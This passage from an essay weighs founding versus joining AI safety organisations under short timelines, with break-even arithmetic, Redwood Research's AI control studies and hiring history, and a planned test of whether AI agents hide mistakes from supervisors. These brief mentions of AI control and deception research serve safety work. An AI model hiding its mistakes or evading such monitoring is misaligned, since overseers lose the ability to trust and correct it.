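The same method works for founding an organisation. Suppose a founder starts in January 2027 and the organisation has no effect for 18 months, the upper end of what a capable private team seems to need. From July 2028, it does M times as much good as the founder would have done at an existing one, where they could have been useful from the first day.

Assume also that decision importance is spread evenly within each period, and that the first period runs from January 2027 to December 2028. The organisation then works for only the last quarter of that period. With the weighted shares it can influence 11 of the first 44 points and all of the remaining 56, or 67 in total, while the founder could have influenced all 100 by joining. Founding breaks even when M is 100 ÷ 67, or about 1.5. In general:

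break-even M = 1 ÷ [chance of success × (1 − 0.75 × share before 2029)]

| Share before 2029 | Break-even M if success is certain | Break-even M if half of such organisations fail |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (unweighted) | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 44% (weighted) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last row is for someone who expects most of the decisions that matter to come in the next two years. With tlevin's weights, the unweighted share before 2029 would have to rise from 15% to about 48% to match that row.

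Greenblatt's shares may already be out of date, because he gave them by June, five months before METR's study of Anthropic. In April he wrote, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that he had almost doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. His 15% share of decision importance is about half the newer probability. Nobody knows whether that ratio would hold, but if it did and the probability rose to 70%, the unweighted share would be 35%, the weighted share 70%, and the break-even M about 2.1.

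### What drives the result

M compares the good the organisation does with the good its staff would otherwise have done. If three co-founders would each have joined an existing group and done equally well there, the organisation has to do 4.5 times as much good as one of them would have done in that job to reach an M of 1.5. Staff who would otherwise have worked outside AI safety add to the organisation's output without increasing the amount of good it has to do. Hobbhahn's claim that many capable people cannot find places in the field therefore matters a great deal.

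The chance of failure affects the break-even M more than the leverage weights do. Moving from the unweighted to the weighted shares raises it by about a third, while a 50% failure rate doubles it. But the doubling assumes that a founder whose organisation fails never does anything useful again. If the founder instead joins an existing body in January 2029, the break-even M with the weighted shares falls from 3.0 to about 2.1. In the 80% case it falls only from 5.0 to 4.5, because most of the important decisions are over by that date.

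Delay matters most to people who expect AI early. With the weighted shares, an organisation that matures in 12 months needs an M of 1.3, and one that takes 24 months needs 1.8. In the 80% case, the figures are 1.7 and 5. Assuming that decisions are spread evenly across the first period may also be too generous. If a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027, many of the decisions about how to use it could come before July 2028. If all of the first period's decisions came before then, an organisation that took 18 months to mature would do no better than one that took 24.

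The calculation leaves out the time it takes to join an existing body, which favours joining. If someone needs six months to find a job and learn it, the break-even M falls to 1.3 with the weighted shares and 2 in the 80% case. The calculation also assumes a new organisation keeps its advantage indefinitely, which favours founding. If it does no better than an existing body after 2032, M has to be about 1.9 with the weighted shares.

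The assumption that an organisation has no effect before it matures fits an evaluator better than a theory group. If Nesov is right that AI researchers could continue unfinished work, a theory group might leave something useful even if it ran out of time. Its break-even M would then be lower, but only if the AIs continuing the work could be trusted with it.

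## Building fast or building well

Each month sooner that an organisation matures gives it an extra month of mature work before transformative AI arrives. Rushing can also make the work worse, and how much this matters depends on what the founders rush. A group can drop a weak first project in a few months, but it may never get rid of an investor who wants different products. Founders therefore do better to set a separate pace for the launch, the first project, hiring, governance and funding.

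### When to launch

Suppose an organisation would do the same amount of good every month from its launch until transformative AI arrives, H months from now. If the founders first spend d months preparing, they have H − d months left to work. The preparation pays off only if it improves each of those months by at least

required improvement = d ÷ (H − d)

| Time spent preparing | AI arrives in 12 months | AI arrives in 5 years | Even chance of either |
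|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | 5% | 9% |
| 6 months | 100% | 11% | 20% |

The last column compares the average number of working months, which is 36 without preparation and 33 or 30 with it. Someone who thinks work counts three times as much if AI arrives early would need improvements of 14% and 33% instead. Three months of preparation is therefore fairly easy to justify unless the founders are nearly sure that AI will arrive within a year.

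Launching too early is also one of the easier mistakes to undo, provided that the group starts small. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn recommended that two to five people work together for half a year to see whether they get on and can find a good research plan. If so, they can expand. Otherwise, they disband with no hard feelings. He suggested that funders offer a group of five $250,000–500,000 for six months. The group does research during the trial, so it loses much less time than it would by spending six months on preparation.

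A commenter on Catalyze Impact's incubator thought that such short trials favour the wrong projects. People with six months to produce a plan will choose something safe, because an ambitious idea that fails may end the organisation. The commenter thought two years of guaranteed money was a more realistic minimum for an exploratory group, and suggested that funders could promise it to the people even if they promise the organisation less. This is a good objection for theory groups, but it matters less for evaluators, who can build a useful test in a few months.

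### How narrow the first project should be

Redwood Research's two main studies of AI control show how much the choice of project can affect speed. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, the first study took two or three people about four months. It used an existing set of coding problems and a simple definition of catastrophe. The second study, Ctrl-Z, extended the work to agents that take many actions in a row, and took 16 or 17 months. The team wanted a realistic setting with many kinds of computer security problem, and building it was painful. Shlegeris made a poor first version, which the researchers used for a long time before anyone improved it. People also kept joining and leaving the team.

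Shlegeris thinks the first study was partly lucky, so founders shouldn't plan on four months. The second study's troubles suggest that founders should get the test setting right before adding people to a project. Greenblatt says projects often go faster when a few people take full responsibility for them, although this can be less efficient for large projects.

A narrow project can still address the wrong question. Redwood had earlier spent more than a year on interpretability, and Shlegeris now thinks it should have spent that time working out what an overall plan for AI safety would look like. The control research came out of that kind of thinking. Ajeya Cotra asked the two researchers at a meeting what they would do if they had to align powerful AI right away, and Greenblatt then worked on the question for weeks, eventually almost full time. On a 12-month horizon, two months of such thinking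 would have to improve the remaining ten months of work by 20% to make up for the lost time, and Redwood's probably improved its work by much more than that.

Founders who choose a bad project can usually switch to another, but switching becomes much harder once they have hired specialists for the first one.

### How fast to hire

Redwood made this mistake. It had six or seven staff in mid-2021 and planned to double its technical staff every six months, which would have turned six people into 96 within two years. Money was plentiful, talented people were arriving, and its leaders expected to find better ways of managing large numbers of safety researchers than others had. By mid-2022 it had about 20 people, many of them interns or part-time.

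*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* later pointed out that Redwood's leaders had little experience of machine learning research and that its research team had already shrunk from 15 to ten. Nate Thomas, then the chief executive, replied that trying to grow too quickly had probably been Redwood's most important mistake, because it strained inexperienced managers and gave some employees an unexpectedly bad time. Holden Karnofsky and Cotra had warned him about it more than once, but Thomas had worried that waiting for a very clear research plan before growing would slow Redwood's learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute.

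Redwood kept shrinking. It had four full-time staff when it wrote the first control paper, and later only Shlegeris and Greenblatt were left. Many people had joined for interpretability or for an earlier project that was not going well, and they left when Redwood lost faith in that work. Some wanted to go and others were encouraged to. For a while the leaders also considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies, so they could not promise anyone a secure job. By the time of the 2025 podcast, Redwood had grown back to 12 people.

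Redwood did its best-known work with a very small staff, but that doesn't prove that small is better, because by then its leaders had learned a lot from the projects that failed. In 2023 Hobbhahn called Redwood a mostly successful experiment, because even on the worst interpretation it had trained many talented researchers. Shlegeris thinks a larger Redwood would have worked far better if either Ethan Perez or Rohin Shah, both of whom he tried to recruit, had joined. Greenblatt is less sure about Perez, who knew less at the time than he does now. Shlegeris concludes that founders should work out what they want to do and what they want to be good at before they hire many people.

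An organisation can reverse fast hiring by shrinking, as Redwood did, but much of the harm falls on its staff. One person on a short contract reported learning from an automated email that Redwood had ended the contract early, though after talking to Shlegeris this person attributed it to poor communication.

Founders write less about growing too slowly. *There should be more alignment-driven startups* describes founders who raise too little money too late, then spend time on fundraising that they could have spent on alignment. Apollo's loss of good candidates in its first year fits this pattern. Being slow to spend money can have a similar effect. Shlegeris hesitated to spend $1 million on a dataset because one employee might be able to halve the price with two weeks' work, and he wondered whether this was cowardice. Greenblatt was tempted to pay more and save the time. At $200,000 a year,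 two weeks of an employee's time costs about $8,000, so that time would have to be worth more than 60 times its cost before it made sense to give up the $500,000 saving. But if everyone else has to wait for the dataset, the delay costs much more than $8,000.

### Whether growth lowers quality

When a group grows quickly, most of its members are new. If nobody leaves, the share who arrived within the past year is

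share of newcomers = yearly growth ÷ (1 + yearly growth)

When a field grows by 25% a year, newcomers make up 20% of it. At 78%, the fastest growth that Ryan Kidd's target for the field implies, they make up 44%. Redwood's plan would have meant 75% newcomers. One of Kidd's readers compared rapid growth to the "Eternal September" of the early internet, when newcomers joined discussion groups faster than existing members could teach them the customs.

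Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he did not really understand this worry. He expects the field to achieve more in total even if growth lowers the average quality of researchers. If people's contributions simply add up, doubling the number of researchers is worthwhile as long as their average quality falls by less than half. He is not sure it will fall, since most smart people don't yet work on AI safety. He also thinks training programmes and funders can keep their standards high and that, as a last resort, funders could slow the field's growth by giving less. The steep fall in MATS's acceptance rate since 2022 suggests that a programme can grow and become more selective at the same time.

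Kidd's main critic, who has long experience choosing grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, replied that this pressure makes selection worse, because rejected applicants who feel they deserve a place learn to imitate what selectors look for and, in the worst case, organise to weaken the field's judgement. The critic compared this to the pressure on elite universities to admit more students and give higher grades. Kidd answered that rejected applicants had not put much pressure on MATS to lower its standards, though they might later, and that such pressure had not ruined the universities.

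The two also disagreed about what had happened at MATS. The critic thought the typical participant had got worse over several rounds, and that by the end half of participants could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected the second claim and pointed to rising mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test. He thought the critic was seeing a shift from theoretical to experimental research. The critic replied that mentor ratings might have risen because newer mentors mostly wanted machine learning skill. A participant in both the fourth and eighth rounds guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The fourth round had more very impressive people but also more very weak ones, and most participants in the eighth were still very concerned about the danger.

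The acceptance rate cannot settle this, because it would fall under either account. Ratings from mentors who taught in several rounds would be better evidence, and the critic wondered whether MATS had them. For now, Kidd has the stronger evidence that participants are technically better, while the critic may be right that fewer think carefully about which research matters. A new evaluator can hire for technical skill if its founders choose the research, but an organisation that expects its recruits to set its direction also needs to test their judgement.

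### Founders without experience

Founders face the same problem of judgement. An ordinary start-up loses its customers if it makes something useless, but a safety nonprofit has no such market to correct it. One of Kidd's readers argued that it is guided mainly by funders, AI companies and whatever has prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kidd's main critic concluded that founders must have their own view of what matters, and wanted them to develop it by writing in public or by working under someone who had already developed one. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, but didn't think this had to mean publishing research or writing on forums.

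Another reader would generally advise people to spend some time in the field before founding an organisation. Founders constantly make difficult decisions without a mentor and often get no clear sign when they are wrong, so there is a good chance that their organisation will be mediocre. This reader struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder, but was happy for less experienced people to join such a co-founder. Someone then asked whether Apollo had anyone highly experienced at the start. That is a fair question, though Apollo's founders at least had a research agenda and had worked together.

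Hobbhahn's view that people learn to lead research by trying is easier to accept on a five-year horizon. Someone who needs a year to learn the job would spend an entire 12-month plan learning it. On short timelines, finding an experienced co-founder is worth some delay, and founders who can't find one would usually do better to join an existing group.

Kidd and the critic also disagreed about how well several young organisations would turn out, and the critic offered to bet on it, with a panel to judge the result after five years, in 2030. Founders who expect transformative AI by 2028 need feedback much sooner, for instance from an experienced evaluator who has no stake in the organisation and agrees to criticise its first test.

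### Recruitment that backfires

Training programmes can have the opposite of their intended effect. A former recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described helping at its workshops between 2018 and 2020, hoping to bring many people into AI safety. The recruiter's most obvious success was a participant who began with little interest in AI safety and decided to work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to help make AI more capable at OpenAI, and was still doing so years later.

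The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, but warned, based on this case, that recruiters may change the course of someone's career after a few conversations, without knowing them well enough to predict what they will do next. The people who are easiest to persuade quickly may also be the most confused about what would help.

Another reader thought safety founders should take fewer risks than ordinary start-up founders. An investor can lose only the money invested, so a portfolio of risky companies can pay off, but the harm an AI safety organisation might do has no such limit. Kidd replied that few safety start-ups could do much harm when so much of the economy is already trying to advance AI. He made exceptions for new companies at the frontier of AI and advocacy groups that damage the cause, and possibly for firms that sell training environments to AI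 companies.

Kidd is probably right about most research groups. A training programme has more reason to be careful because it cannot undo a participant's career change. Before expanding, it could run a small first round, ask participants where they hope to work, and track what they do afterwards. On a 12-month horizon there is no time for a second round, so the programme would do better to train people who have already chosen an employer or a project in safety.

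### Governance in the first year

An operations manager with 12 years' experience of young nonprofits in other sectors lists three failures, besides hiring in the wrong order, that recur in their first year. The founders have no board or agreed way of making decisions, so they are unprepared when a funder raises the issue or a quarrel makes it urgent. They put off tedious work such as data protection and financial checks, and may then be unable to accept money or employ people legally. They also have no regular meetings where people say who is doing what by when, so everything goes through one founder.

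The manager is new to AI safety and gives no examples from the field. Hobbhahn worried about operations before he started Apollo but soon stopped, because good people wanted the work and outside help was available. He thought operations mattered little for a few people on a six-month trial but a lot for a group committed to continuing. A host organisation can handle payroll and contracts from the start, but the founders still have to decide which of them has the final say.

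Skipping this work saves a few weeks at most. Founders can add many policies later, but ownership is harder to sort out afterwards. When Apollo Research became a company, it hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to keep, then bought it from its nonprofit. Luthien had nothing to buy, because its founders had assigned their work directly to the new company when they set it up. Both approaches are legitimate, but assigning the work at the start takes less time. Co-founders should also agree early on what happens if one of them leaves, because agreeing will be harder once they have fallen out.

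### Taking investors' money

Some founders take investment because they think grants are too slow. Luthien gave speed as its main reason for becoming a public benefit corporation. The accelerator it joined accepted only for-profit organisations, the market for coding agents was changing faster than grants arrived, and the US tax authority had not yet decided whether donations to the founders' nonprofit would be tax-deductible. Investors do not seem to mind the legal form. In a comment on *The case for AGI safety products*, a founder of Fulcrum Research said no investor had cared that it was a public benefit corporation when it raised its first money, and believed the same was true of Theorem Labs, another safety start-up.

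*Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, by an AI safety career adviser, recommends trying the nonprofit route first. Donors influence what a nonprofit does, but they usually also want to improve the world, whereas customers mostly want something that improves their own lives right away. One reader replied that a company quickly learns from its customers whether its work is useful, while a nonprofit can spend a year on something that only sounds good to funders. The reader thought this mattered most for work such as auditing and testing.

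In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn accepts both points. He thinks a safety company is a good idea only if what it learns from customers also helps with far more capable future systems. Monitoring AI agents may meet this condition, though he says nobody has verified this in practice. Even then, customers might pay more for monitors that measure how capable their agents are, and the company might move its staff to that work. It might also find AI companies too small a market, turn to ordinary businesses, and end up with products from which it learns little about advanced AI.

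A commenter on his essay was less worried, because successful start-ups often change direction. A company could first build whatever sells, then return to safety work a year later with more money and a bigger team. This might work if transformative AI is ten years away, but if a SAR arrives in 2027, the company will have spent the decisive year building products unrelated to safety.

Founders can try to protect themselves. Apollo Research reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo holds that seat now, and a board of six would have two. Mission directors could not on their own block a decision that needs only a majority, but they would know about a change of direction early and could object. Luthien has postponed filling a similar seat and set no deadline.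 Its founders' shares carry seven times the normal voting rights. If all other shares have one vote each, the founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the shares. This protects the mission from investors, but not from founders who persuade themselves to do more profitable work.

Apollo still does work that customers don't pay for. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes an office that would develop policy on scheming and loss of control, with more hiring for research, policy and national security planned for later in the year. Hobbhahn also testified to the US Senate about scheming that autumn. But Apollo announced the investment only in January, and investors may apply more pressure when they expect larger returns.

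Taking investment is the hardest of these decisions to reverse. Hobbhahn has warned that some investors and employees will care only about the product and will resist a return to research. He suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration before the founders choose a legal form. The money would become shares if they started a company and a donation if they started a nonprofit. This fits well with his six-month trial, and founders who can get such an offer should prefer it to investment on day one.

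### One evaluation group, two plans

Suppose three experienced evaluators with a willing host start work in January 2027 to test whether AI agents hide mistakes from their human supervisors. They draw up two plans, one for having 12 months to make a difference and one for having five years. Each person costs $200,000 a year, which is the middle of Hobbhahn's range. All the other numbers are invented.

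| Decision | 12-month plan | 5-year plan | If forecasts change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | One test on public models, released by the end of March | The same test, released by the end of June after outside review | Keep the subject; revisit the date |
| Hiring | Five people from January; no new recruitment after April | Three people until June, then six; more once others use the test | Revisit |
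| Decision-making | One founder has the final say; written rules on ownership and departures | The same | Keep |
| Legal form | Stay with the host; donations only | Stay with the host in 2027; decide about investors after June | Keep the host; revisit investment |
| Reserves | Two months of costs, to pay staff while closing | Nine months of costs by the end of 2027 | Revisit |
| Closing conditions | Join another group in September if nobody has agreed to use the test; otherwise close in December unless there is a reason to renew | Disband in June if the team works badly; close in mid-2028 if nobody uses the test | Keep the condition about use; revisit the dates |

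The 12-month plan costs $1.17 million: $1 million for the year's work and about $170,000 for closing. The five-year plan costs $300,000 until June, $600,000 for the rest of the year, and $900,000 in reserves. That total of $1.8 million in 2027 is over 50% more than the 12-month plan, although it pays for slightly less work that year (54 person-months instead of 60). The reserve helps the group survive a slow funding round in 2028. A group following the 12-month plan would do more good by spending that money immediately.

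Late hiring makes little sense in the shorter plan. If recruitment takes three months and learning the job takes two, a search that begins in January leaves seven months of useful work before the end of the year. One that begins in April leaves four, and one that begins in July leaves one, before counting the time colleagues spend training the new hire. In the five-year plan, a July search still leaves 49 months.

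Both plans depend on somebody using the test. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* criticises Apollo's published strategy for assuming that regulations would require outside audits and action on worrying results, when no such regulations existed. California's plan to license evaluators might eventually create demand for outside audits, but it is not yet law. The group should therefore find a first user who would want the test without a new law, such as an AI company's safety team or the UK's AI Security Institute, and show them an early version.

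An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, so the 12-month group could close in December, just before companies had to let evaluators in. A law that has passed and will create work for the group is a good reason to renew, but a vague hope of regulation isn't, because founders can nearly always find a reason to carry on.

The founders don't have to choose between the plans in January. The test, the host and the rules for decisions are the same in both, and a team that aims for March can still take until June if it turns out to have more time. The main exception is hiring the two extra evaluators, who would be of little use to the 12-month plan if they came after the spring. If the founders can find two people who already know the work, they could offer them contracts until the end of June, at a cost of up to $200,000. By then the founders should know whether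 California has passed an urgent law, and perhaps whether AI research has sped up further. They could then extend the contracts or return to the slower plan without having promised anyone a permanent job.
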